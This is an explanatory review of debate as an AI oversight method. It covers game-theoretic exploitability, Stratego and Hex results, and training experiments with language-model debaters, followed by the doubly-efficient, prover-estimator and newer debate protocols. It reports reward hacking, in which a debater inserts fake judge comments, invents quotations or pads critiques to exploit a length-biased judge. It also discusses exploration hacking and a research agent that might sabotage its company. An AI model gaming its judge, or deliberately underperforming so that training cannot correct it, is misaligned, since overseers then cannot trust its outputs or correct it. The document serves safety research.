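Many researchers long assumed that ordinary policy gradient methods would fail in games with hidden information because of cycling. Rudolph and colleagues tested this on five games small enough that they could compute exploitability exactly: a version of liar's dice, and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves.

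They define the exploitability of a pair of strategies as half the difference between the best result any first player could get against the second player's strategy and the worst result the first player's strategy could get against any opponent. Suppose Alice always uses argument 2 and Bob always prepares rebuttal 2. The best reply to Bob wins with probability 0.9, and the best reply to Alice holds her to a win probability of 0.4, so the exploitability is 0.25. At equilibrium, both results equal the value of the game, so the exploitability is zero.

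Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms. Three were general-purpose policy gradient methods, including PPO, which developers often use to train language models. The other four were designed for games and drew on ideas such as fictitious play and CFR. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings, then ran the best five again from ten new random starting points, for about 7,000 runs. None of the specialised algorithms outperformed the general-purpose ones. They think earlier researchers may have used too little regularisation, because the settings that work in games are unusual for single-player tasks.

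This makes it more plausible that the usual training methods for language models could also work for debate. But each run had 10 million steps in a game with 6 to 27 million information sets, or roughly one step for every one to three information sets. In a text debate, the ratio of steps to information sets is practically zero. Four of the five games are also quite similar, and Rudolph and colleagues don't claim that their results are conclusive.

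In a version of Hex, an algorithm that repeatedly adds new best replies found an exact equilibrium from some random starting points but not from others, even with the same settings. Without an exact calculation of the distance from equilibrium, it would have been hard to tell which runs had succeeded. Playing the resulting strategies against each other isn't a reliable substitute, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

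### A champion at Stratego

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe Ataraxos, the newer Stratego program that Zewe reported on, in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, which appeared in Nature in September 2026. Ataraxos learned entirely through self-play from 163 million finished games. The policy gradient run took one week on 16 graphics processors, and training another network, which predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, took four days on four processors. Training cost less than $8,000 in total. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepMind's earlier Stratego program cost between $3 million and $4.5 million to train.

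Sokota and colleagues credit much of this to matching the strength of regularisation to the size of the updates. Early in training, the regularisation pulls the program strongly towards random play, and the updates are large. Both then shrink on a fixed schedule, which prevents cycling without permanently keeping the program close to the reference strategy. When the researchers weakened the regularisation too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then lost most of its randomness. After that it learned little and was often easy to exploit.

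Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost one and drew four. The match was a serious attempt to find weaknesses, since Niemeijer had three weeks, knew that the program wouldn't adapt to his play, and earned $100 for each win. In Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces per player, Ataraxos programs played 100 games against him and won 57, lost 35 and drew eight. The program also searches during play, simulating continuations to refine each move of its learned strategy.

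Sokota and colleagues measured playing strength rather than exploitability, because measuring exploitability requires calculating a perfect reply, which is infeasible in a game as large as Stratego. To check for cycling, they had 22 saved versions of the program from different stages of training play each other, with 2,000 games for each pair. Later versions generally beat earlier ones, including much earlier ones. The rock-paper-scissors model would fail this test, because its version after 14 updates loses to its version after four.

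Results against people depend heavily on who the opponents are. Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had already left the website where DeepMind's program won its ranked matches in 2022. At the 2023 world championship, the same program won 19 games and lost nine, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it faced. Even a superhuman record doesn't exclude large weaknesses. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that beat the superhuman Go program KataGo in over 97% of games by leading it into blunders.

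Self-play is also much slower in debate than in Stratego. The Stratego simulator can update millions of board positions per second, and the rules determine the winner without a judge. In a debate, a language model has to write every speech and a judge has to read it.

### Training debaters

The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the first experiments in training debaters, which used stories. Debaters who had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words argued in front of a judge who hadn't, and they could show the judge verified quotations from it. An attempt at Anthropic in 2023 found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy, but Arnesen, Rein and Michael found one in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They assigned each debater one of two answers to defend and trained on comparisons between speeches. They measured skill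 by win rates against other versions of the model, which ranked the debaters but didn't show how far any of them was from equilibrium.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) went further in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge provides the reward. A model is reward hacking when it learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task. Kenton and colleagues used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, which they kept out of the debate training and used only to measure its results.

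The debater was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. A debate works like this:

1. Alice reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob, who is the same network with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a critique. Depending on the run, he has a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.
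3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the fraction of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. Either can lose points for breaking the format or length rules.

To train Bob, the program samples several critiques of one fixed solution so that it can compare them on the same task. It trains Alice in a similar way, and both sets of results update the shared network.

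For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained a model without Bob, using only the judge's opinion of Alice's solution. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob. These appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

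With Bob, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% on problems the model hadn't trained on, compared with 72.6% without Bob. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The stability matters more than the two extra percentage points, because when the correct answers are unknown, nobody can tell when to stop training before the method collapses.

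Bob learned to point out skipped steps and, less usefully, to quibble about the wording of problems. By late in training he rarely conceded that a solution was correct, even in runs where he was instructed to, because he received almost no reward for conceding.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, results got worse, and Bob often invented quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice write a rebuttal made the judge more accurate and brought her own accuracy close to its level with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. But she also resorted to writing in capital letters and making accusations.

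They also told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction, and she ended up solving the problems about as well as usual. This shows that the reward can override a prompt, which is easier than overriding a goal a model acquired in training.

All these successes depended on the word limit. In preliminary experiments without one, Bob's critiques became very long and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favours length. Kenton and colleagues consider hacking the judge the default outcome unless designers restrict the players. From their perspective, the unrestricted run failed, but it may have been closer to its equilibrium than the later, more useful runs were to theirs. If long critiques beat this judge whatever Alice writes, then in an equilibrium of the unrestricted game Bob writes long critiques and wins.

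### Did the debaters approach equilibrium?

Kenton and colleagues note that a stable win rate in self-play doesn't show that learning has finished, because both sides may be changing at the same speed. They therefore matched each version of Alice against versions of Bob from up to 5% of the training run earlier or later, and did the same for each version of Bob. Alice improved against fixed versions of Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob improved against fixed versions of Alice until about 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycling.

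The rock-paper-scissors model helps to interpret this. Its version after 14 updates gets very different scores depending on the opponent:

| Opponent | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Itself | 0 |
| The version after 13 updates | +0.09 |
| The version after 4 updates | −0.34 |
| A player who always chooses paper | −0.80 |

When compared with neighbouring versions, this model appears to improve steadily. The debaters plateaued instead, which is evidence against a fast cycle of this kind, but the test could miss a slow cycle because it didn't match versions from distant parts of the run. The plateau also shows only that this training procedure had stopped finding improvements. A critique of 150 words is about 200 tokens long, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens Bob has around 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible critiques of each solution, and there may be a much better one that he never tried.

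This was the closest the experiment came to measuring the distance from equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues report no exploitability figure. They mainly measure accuracy and the quality of the judge's verdicts, which don't indicate that distance, because debaters can be far from equilibrium and still give mostly correct answers.

### Searching for a stronger opponent

Measuring exploitability exactly requires finding the best possible strategy against each debater. Freezing Alice's strategy makes this simpler, because Bob no longer faces an opponent who adapts, but finding the best of all his possible strategies is still difficult. Estimating how well any particular strategy does against her is easy. With 10,000 debates, the margin of error on a win rate is about one percentage point.

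In practice, researchers can train an exploiter, a new model whose only goal is to beat the frozen one. For Kenton and colleagues' debaters, they would freeze the finished Alice and train a new Bob against her under the same word limit, then freeze the finished Bob and train a new Alice against him. Suppose the original Alice wins 75% of the votes in self-play. If the new Bob holds her to 60%, and the new Alice wins 80% against the old Bob, then the exploitability of the original pair is at least half the difference, or 0.10, even though nobody knows the value of the game.

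Training exploiters gives only a lower bound on exploitability. An exploiter that succeeds proves that a weakness exists, and anyone can check this by running more debates. But if the two new models reach only 74% and 76%, we have shown that exploitability is at least 0.01. The original pair could still be close to equilibrium, or a better exploiter could beat it by a wide margin.

Suppose the judge has a hidden three-token password that always makes Bob win. An exploiter that tries a billion random strings has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Its failure would be almost no evidence that the frozen Alice is near equilibrium, and she would in fact lose every debate to a Bob who knew the password.

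Real weaknesses are usually easier to find than that, but exploiters can also fail to learn things well within their abilities. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for classifying a fixed model's solutions as right or wrong, and he learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or that the judge was too hard to persuade. An exploiter would learn from the same judge, so it could miss a weakness for the same reasons. It may also share the debaters' blind spots if it starts from the same model.

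An exploiter's failure to find a weakness is more informative if it has reliably found weaknesses elsewhere. In Rudolph and colleagues' five games, researchers can compare a trained exploiter's result with the exact answer, which takes less than two minutes to compute. Text debates have no such exact answer, but researchers could plant weaknesses, for example by secretly instructing the judge to favour any critique that mentions a certain theorem, and count how often exploiters find them. If exploiters found 95 out of 100, a later failure to find any would be decent evidence that the debaters have no similar weaknesses, but much weaker evidence about kinds of weakness that nobody had thought to plant.

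## Does a debate guarantee require solving the whole tree?

A search for exploiters can miss a weakness. A mathematical proof could rule one out without examining every transcript. Some enormous games have winning strategies that can be stated in one sentence. If debate is one of them, the size of its tree matters much less than the last few calculations suggest.

### Two games with a known winner

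In Nim, two players take turns removing as many counters as they like from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Starting from heaps of 3, 4 and 5, there are about 431,000 ways to play. The first player can always win, using a little binary arithmetic:

| Heap | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The nim-sum has a 1 in every column that contains an odd number of 1s. Here it is 010, or 2. A player wins by leaving a nim-sum of zero after each of their moves, and the only way to do that here is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1.

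The opponent's next move changes a single heap, so at least one column becomes odd and the nim-sum is no longer zero. The first player can always return it to zero. She finds the leftmost odd column, picks a heap with a 1 there, and flips that heap's digits in all the odd columns. The leftmost flip turns a 1 into a 0, so the heap shrinks and the move is legal. For example, if the opponent cuts the 5 to 2, the heaps are 1, 4 and 2, and she cuts the 4 to 3. An empty table has a nim-sum of zero, which the opponent's moves never leave, so she takes the last counter.

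With 1,000 heaps there are more than 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways to play, but applying the rule takes only one pass through the heaps. The proof covers every reply without listing any of them because it uses the rules of Nim. An algorithm that could only play out games and see who won would have no such shortcut.

Hex, by contrast, has a short proof, found by John Nash, that the first player can win. Players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect their own two sides, and a draw is impossible. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could put a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy herself, since an extra stone never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible. So the first player must have a winning strategy, but the proof doesn't give any of its moves.

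A debate before an ordinary human judge is closer to Hex, because we know that optimal strategies exist but have no rule for playing them. Designers can choose the rules of a debate, though, and some rules make it more like Nim. In the debate about counting primes, an honest Alice has a simple strategy, which is to state the true count for each half of the range, but she has to count the primes to follow it. A useful debate strategy needs to be both short to describe and easy to compute, as the nim-sum rule is.

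### Making honesty affordable

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) designs debates with such a strategy. "Doubly efficient" refers to limits on both the debaters and the judge. An honest debater must need only polynomial time. The judge's time may grow only in proportion to the length of the question and of a single query to a human, and the number of human judgements should ideally stay fixed however long the argument is. The honest debater must win reliably within these limits against every opponent, including one with unlimited computing power.

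Suppose there is a procedure of T steps for answering a question, and some steps call for a human judgement. In the simplest version, human judgements are perfectly predictable and the debate goes like this:

1. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob carries it out too. If his results differ from hers, he names the first step where they do.
3. The judge checks that one step, taking the earlier results as given.

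If Alice is honest, every step is correct and no objection can succeed. If her final answer is wrong, her record must contain a first wrong result. All the results before it are right, so the error must be in that step itself, and the judge will see it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a procedure of T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps. For a million-step procedure, that is about 20 million steps, ignoring constant factors. If each step produces one bit, Alice could write any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different records, or about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰, so the game tree is far larger than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. Neither debater has to search through these records. When the true answer is yes, Alice has an efficient strategy that wins against any strategy Bob uses, and when it is no, Bob has one that wins against any strategy Alice uses. Proving this guarantee does not require solving the tree.

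Human judgements vary, so a second version lets Alice give probabilities. In an example from the paper, she reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one for a methodological flaw. She says 3/4 of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4.

Small errors in such probabilities can add up over a long procedure. The theorem therefore uses a number K, defined so that shifting every human judgement's probability by δ shifts the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements grows with K² but doesn't depend on T. Even with K = 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million samples to settle one objection, because it has to detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's probability. A version that the researchers checked by computer uses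 different constants. The theorem describes how the requirements grow and doesn't estimate how many samples a debate would need in practice.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the judge's effort need not be the bottleneck. It counts how many bits of a debate a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough, which is 33 bits for a billion gates.

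The debaters have more to do than the judge. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out the entire argument in enough detail for a person to check any step. For a large piece of software, she would have to document how and why every part works. The honest strategy also assumes that both debaters can predict what people would say. If Alice has to come up with a plan before defending it, the theorem assumes she already has the plan. It limits only the work of checking that the plan works, which may take a million steps, and finding the plan could take far longer.

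### Flaws that nobody can find

In the original form of debate, the debaters don't have to write everything out, because they focus on one disputed part at a time. This works only if Bob can tell which part is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that a dishonest debater can often prevent him from doing so with an obfuscated argument, one that both sides know is flawed although neither can find the flaw.

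They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Computers can quickly verify that a number this size isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks a number X and says that there are no factors below X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which without knowing roughly where the factors are.

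If he guesses, Alice splits the range he picked and he has to guess again. The smaller factor is below 2¹⁰²⁴, so it can take 1,024 rounds of halving to get down to a single number, and Bob's chance of guessing right every time is about 10⁻³⁰⁸. He has a winning strategy with a short description, which is to always choose the half that contains the factor. But if we allow only strategies that a feasible program can carry out, he may have no winning strategy, and lying can become Alice's best play, so a debate with an honest equilibrium in theory can have a dishonest one in practice.

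Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long. They were more concerned by their experiments, in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater would choose a subclaim that was probably true if their answer was right and about 50% likely to be true if it was wrong. They would then defend that subclaim with another chosen the same way. After enough repetitions, they were either defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

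Honest arguments could look much the same, with dozens of steps and a conclusion that one mistake would overturn. In one pair of honest arguments, the largest disagreement at the final steps was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. Alice could win by obfuscating if the judge trusted every argument in which Bob couldn't find a flaw, but she would lose with long, true arguments if the judge distrusted them all. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if checking parts of it at random would probably expose a flaw, which requires the argument either to be small or to stay correct unless many parts fail.

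### Asking Bob for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each combination of them is to be true. The original version contained an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. The researchers corrected it in July 2026, and the corrected protocol works like this:

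1. Alice says whether the main claim is true. Bob gives a probability p that it is.
2. Alice says whether p is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A program draws one combination at random using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the claim would then be true.
5. If Alice said that p was too low, she earns the result (1 for true, 0 for false) minus p. If she said it was too high, she earns p minus the result. If she said it was about right, she earns nothing.
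6. Alice picks one subclaim, Bob's probability for it becomes the new p, and they repeat the process from step 2.
7. After d levels, a person judges the last subclaim, and Alice earns or loses points in the same way.

Bob's payoff is the opposite of Alice's. The stakes start small and grow by a factor of ρ at each level, reaching 1 at the end. Before the first level, Alice can earn a prize of 1/ρ^(d+1). The program draws "true" with probability p and gives her the prize if the draw matches her answer.

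The number ρ measures how stable the argument is. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. Suppose a conclusion depends on what the majority of studies found, and two-thirds of the studies support it. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. If a quarter of them, picked at random, are wrong, each has a 25% chance of being wrong but the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ = 4. If a proof has 1,000 essential steps and exactly one of them, picked at random, is wrong, each step has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong but the proof is certain to fail, so ρ = 1,000.

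An example with ρ = 4 and two levels shows why lying doesn't help Bob. Suppose the main claim is true and Alice says so, but Bob gives it a probability of only 0.3. This reduces her expected opening prize by 0.7/64, or 0.011. She then says his estimate is too low. If he gives accurate probabilities for her subclaims, the result is "true" and she earns 0.7/16, or 0.044.

Bob can avoid an immediate loss by doubting the subclaims enough to keep the claim's overall probability at 0.3. But the argument is 4-stable, so his probability for at least one subclaim must be off by 0.7/4 = 0.175 or more. Alice picks that subclaim, and the stakes quadruple, so he would again lose at least 0.044 by being accurate at this level. If he spreads the error over another level, it shrinks by at most a factor of 4 while the stakes grow by a factor of 4, and he loses the same 0.044 at the final human judgement.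 Whenever his error is exposed, he loses at least four times as much as he saved.

When Alice lies, Bob can keep her from gaining on average by stating his uncertainty about where the error is. Suppose she claims that RSA-2048 is prime and divides the possible factors into ten ranges that look equally likely to contain one. Bob says that exactly one range contains a factor and gives each a 10% chance of being that range, which is consistent with his view that the number isn't prime. Alice then picks a range. If she says that Bob's 90% probability of it containing no factor is too low, she earns 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the time, before adjusting for the stakes. Her average gain is therefore zero, even though Bob hasn't found a factor.

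The same reply defeats a true argument that depends on every one of its steps. Barnes made this objection in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. She didn't think the protocol solved the original examples, which required telling fragile true arguments from obfuscated false ones. Prover-estimator debate rejects both. This is a safe way to fail, but a debater who knows the right answer can still lose because they have no stable argument for it.

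### What the theorem needs from Bob

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower gives a best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in every approximate equilibrium with Alice as leader, she answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions correctly. The theorem assumes that for nearly all questions she has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it. Bob's strategy may depend on hers, but Irving explained in the comments that Bob must also know what Alice knows, for example because they are copies of the same model. If Alice were a much stronger model, she might be able to steer the debate in ways he couldn't defend against.

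The theorem applies only to very close approximations of an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain ε/ρ^(d+1) or more by deviating. With ρ = 4, five levels and ε = 0.01, it guarantees 95% accuracy only if the possible gain is below 2.4 millionths. It gives no guarantee for a 0.01-equilibrium of the same game.

Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. Up to constant factors, his strategy takes at most

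q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

steps, each of which may call Alice's model. Here n is the length of the question in bits, and η is the precision he needs, which is ε/ρ^(d+1) for the equilibrium theorem. If q is fixed, this can grow more slowly than the whole tree of subclaims. But suppose each claim is the majority verdict of three true subclaims, so that ρ = 1.5. With ten levels, a 1,000-bit question and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 10¹⁶ steps, while the tree has only 59,049 final subclaims. A debate still needs just one human judgement instead of 59,049, and a much smaller Bob may exist. The formula is an upper limit, and its advantage over the full tree appears only for much deeper arguments.

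The proof also doesn't provide a usable way to build Bob. Its procedure starts with a Bob who considers every combination of subclaims equally likely. If some test based on Alice's behaviour can distinguish his probabilities from the truth, the procedure adjusts them and repeats. A theorem about regret guarantees that this stops after a limited number of adjustments, so the final Bob is reasonably small. But every adjustment uses the true answers, which take an exponential amount of computing to find, and the researchers acknowledge that the procedure "cannot be run". Like the proof that the first player in Hex has a winning strategy, this one shows that a good strategy exists without giving a practical way to find it.

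### A strategy that Bob can carry out

Li and colleagues solved this part of the problem in October 2026. In their protocol, Alice again splits each claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob first calculates how stable her argument is. If it is less stable than the rules allow, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random and they continue from there until a person judges the last one.

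Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, but most don't. She must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers she listed as supportive, so if Bob picks one of those at random, he finds a false report at least 25% of the time. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single false report could change the outcome, and Bob objects that the argument is too fragile. In general, he uses one linear program to calculate both how stable the argument is and the probability with which to pick each subclaim. He doesn't need to know which subclaim is false, and his instructions don't depend on Alice's strategy.

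If her main answer is wrong, each level preserves the error with probability at least 1/ρ, so a debate with d levels catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that probability is at least 1 in 1,024, and about 3,100 debates would catch her with 95% probability. Checking the full tree, with 99 subclaims at each split, would take 9.5 billion judgements. The result also holds for each question, whereas the prover-estimator guarantee is an average over questions.

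This is the closest any of these protocols comes to Nim. Bob has a short rule that works against every dishonest Alice. An honest Alice also has a simple strategy if she can find a stable argument and knows the answer to each part of it.

The protocol's weakness is that a single debate gives little incentive to be honest. In the example, Alice always wins if she is honest, but she may still win 99.9% of the time if she always lies. A 0.05-equilibrium could therefore consist entirely of lies. If the person judging the last subclaim also makes random mistakes 1% of the time, Alice loses 1% of her debates when she is honest and may lose only 1.1% when she lies. Basing each training reward on thousands of debates would make the difference clear, but training would then need thousands of times as many debates.

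Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can query but not inspect. When the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ judgements to check it, counting Bob's own predictions of what a person would say. A proof with 1,000 essential steps therefore needs about 1,000 checks.

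### Showing that training gets there

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Part of their argument is that the agent has learned to play the debate game well. Within that part, they separate the claim that efficient models in approximate equilibrium exist from the claim that training has found them.

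For the first claim, they ask for a mathematical proof in which Bob needs at most a polynomial factor more computing power than Alice. The corrected prover-estimator theorem provides much of what they ask for when the number of subclaims per split is fixed. It leaves open the empirical questions of whether real research questions have stable arguments and whether a model can answer all the subclaims.

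The second claim has much weaker support. To show that training has converged, Buhl and colleagues would look for diminishing returns and check that the model's outputs seem reasonable. That could indicate a local equilibrium, where small changes to either model no longer help, but they would still have to show that no large change would help. As evidence, they note that computers can solve tabular Stackelberg games in time linear in the size of the table, though they add that their game is not tabular. This evidence is even weaker than they suggest, because a table for a 1,000-token debate has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries.

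They also ask for evidence against exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying a successful strategy so that training won't reinforce it. They suggest training another model to predict whether more exploration would help, sampling many answers from a trusted model to see what the debater might be missing, and training a new Bob against a frozen Alice. They don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee from any of these. They think exploration hacking is the main obstacle, but call this view "mostly a hunch". The hidden password is a reason to doubt it, because a debater can fail to find the password without holding back.

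*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) argues that most debate theory skips the problem of learning, since a winning strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it. In the paper's model, the debaters know only that the judge belongs to some class of possible judges. They propose answers, argue, and see the verdicts, but never the true answers. For some classes, debaters who compete can't learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate to learn about the judge make only a fixed number of mistakes. These are constructed examples, so they don't imply that competition usually fails, but they rule out any general theorem that competing debaters will learn whatever the judge could teach them.

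Lechner and colleagues also show that a few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes. For any constant d above 1, there are problems on which the best deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes with a reliable judge, but on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. With d = 10, 100 wrong verdicts could lead to about 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is meant to see the correct labels, the number of mistakes stays much closer to the number of wrong labels.

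There is little experimental evidence about these newer protocols so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train prover-estimator debaters with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Neither role learned to play well, but the models were small and the debates were shallow.

The theory no longer requires debaters with unlimited computing power, at least for questions with arguments that are stable or short enough to write out. Training still has to find the honest strategy, and developers still have to rule out a dishonest one that scores better. In prover-estimator debate, the theorem guarantees that some efficient Bob can keep Alice from gaining by lying. If the Bob in training is weaker than that one, Alice may score higher by lying, and her high score will look like success. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always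 faces something close to a best reply. Checking how close he has come again means measuring exploitability, but with a much smaller margin for error. Measuring a payoff to within 2.4 millionths would take on the order of 10¹¹ debates against each opponent.
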